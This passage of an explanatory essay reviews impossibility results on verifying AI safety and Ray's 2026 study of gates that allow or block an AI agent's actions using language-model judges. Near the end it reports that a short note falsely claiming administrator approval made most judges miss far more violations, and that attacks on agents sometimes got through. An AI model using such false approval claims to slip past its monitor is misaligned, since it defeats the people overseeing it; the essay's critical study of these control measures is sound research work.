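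- If A answers "no", B must answer "no" too, and B is right only if A answers "yes".

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so at most one of the two devices can infer the other. This is like matching pennies, except that each device is meant to be right rather than to win.

The proof assumes that every setup of A can occur with every setup of B. If A's question depends on B's, the contradictory pair may never arise, and the two devices may be able to infer each other. The theorem also concerns guaranteed answers, so it allows both robots to be right most of the time. It also allows both to know that B is too far away to reach the corridor in time. Wolpert's earlier *Physical limits of inference* (2007) considers more powerful devices, analogous to universal computers, and concludes that no universe can contain more than one.

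### What the 2026 papers prove about AI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that no AI system can be both fully general and permanently verifiable as safe. The theorems behind this are mostly classical and correct, but they don't support such a broad claim. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a particular general system may still be easy to verify. For example, a program that can carry out any computation but has no way to send "enter" will clearly never send it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure can check any one fixed, finite system. He argues that no procedure can establish that a property holds across all possible finite systems, but A needs to know only about B.

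The paper's new theorem shows that no procedure can always determine whether a self-rewriting program's safety status will stay the same after the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita infers that this remains impossible even if the program is known to be safe now, which doesn't follow. In the paper's example, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the rewrite leaves an output for at most one input. No program is safe after that rewrite, so the only difficulty is finding out whether the program is safe now. Anyone who knows that it is safe also knows that its status will change.

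Another theorem shows that a checker can miss faults if it only tests a program on finitely many inputs, as with the combination locks, but this doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that the supervisor would then need its own supervisor. Proof-carrying code is a counterexample for any property that the supervised AI can prove, because a small, fixed program can check the proof.

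*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies a similar argument to whether a system counts as generally intelligent, and concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own general intelligence. A system could avoid this problem by accepting only changes it can show to be improvements.

Pérez-Acle is more careful, and points out that the theorems describe the worst case and don't show that deployed agents fail. The paper opens with Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a person or allow one to come to harm. But its safety theorem covers only one precisely defined forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle acknowledges is not a model of harm.

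*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that allow or block each action just before an AI agent takes it. A gate doesn't have to predict the agent, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. If the agent is an assistant that makes payments, a gate can enforce a daily limit by keeping a running total. But it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't undo a payment, and blocking the payment would also stop an assistant that was going to confirm it. Ray proves that a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can detect in time to block them.

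Even for a gate, no procedure can always tell whether its rules would ever block anything if those rules can use two counters that go up and down. The question is decidable if the rules can only count upwards and compare each total with a fixed limit.

Ray's exact guarantee assumes that the gate has the relevant facts. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers depends on recognising personal data, and the gate has to leave this to a fallible judge, such as a language model. The guarantee is then statistical, and holds only if violations in use resemble the ones used to calibrate the judge. When Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss no more than 5% of violations, every one of them blocked everything. We can learn little about the judges from this result, because guaranteeing that limit requires at least 19 known violations for calibration, and Ray had only 35 to split between calibration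 and testing.

In a live test with small language models, the stricter of two gates reduced successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. When a short note claimed that an administrator had approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Ray calls the gates "certified" but makes clear that the word refers only to the guarantees under these assumptions.
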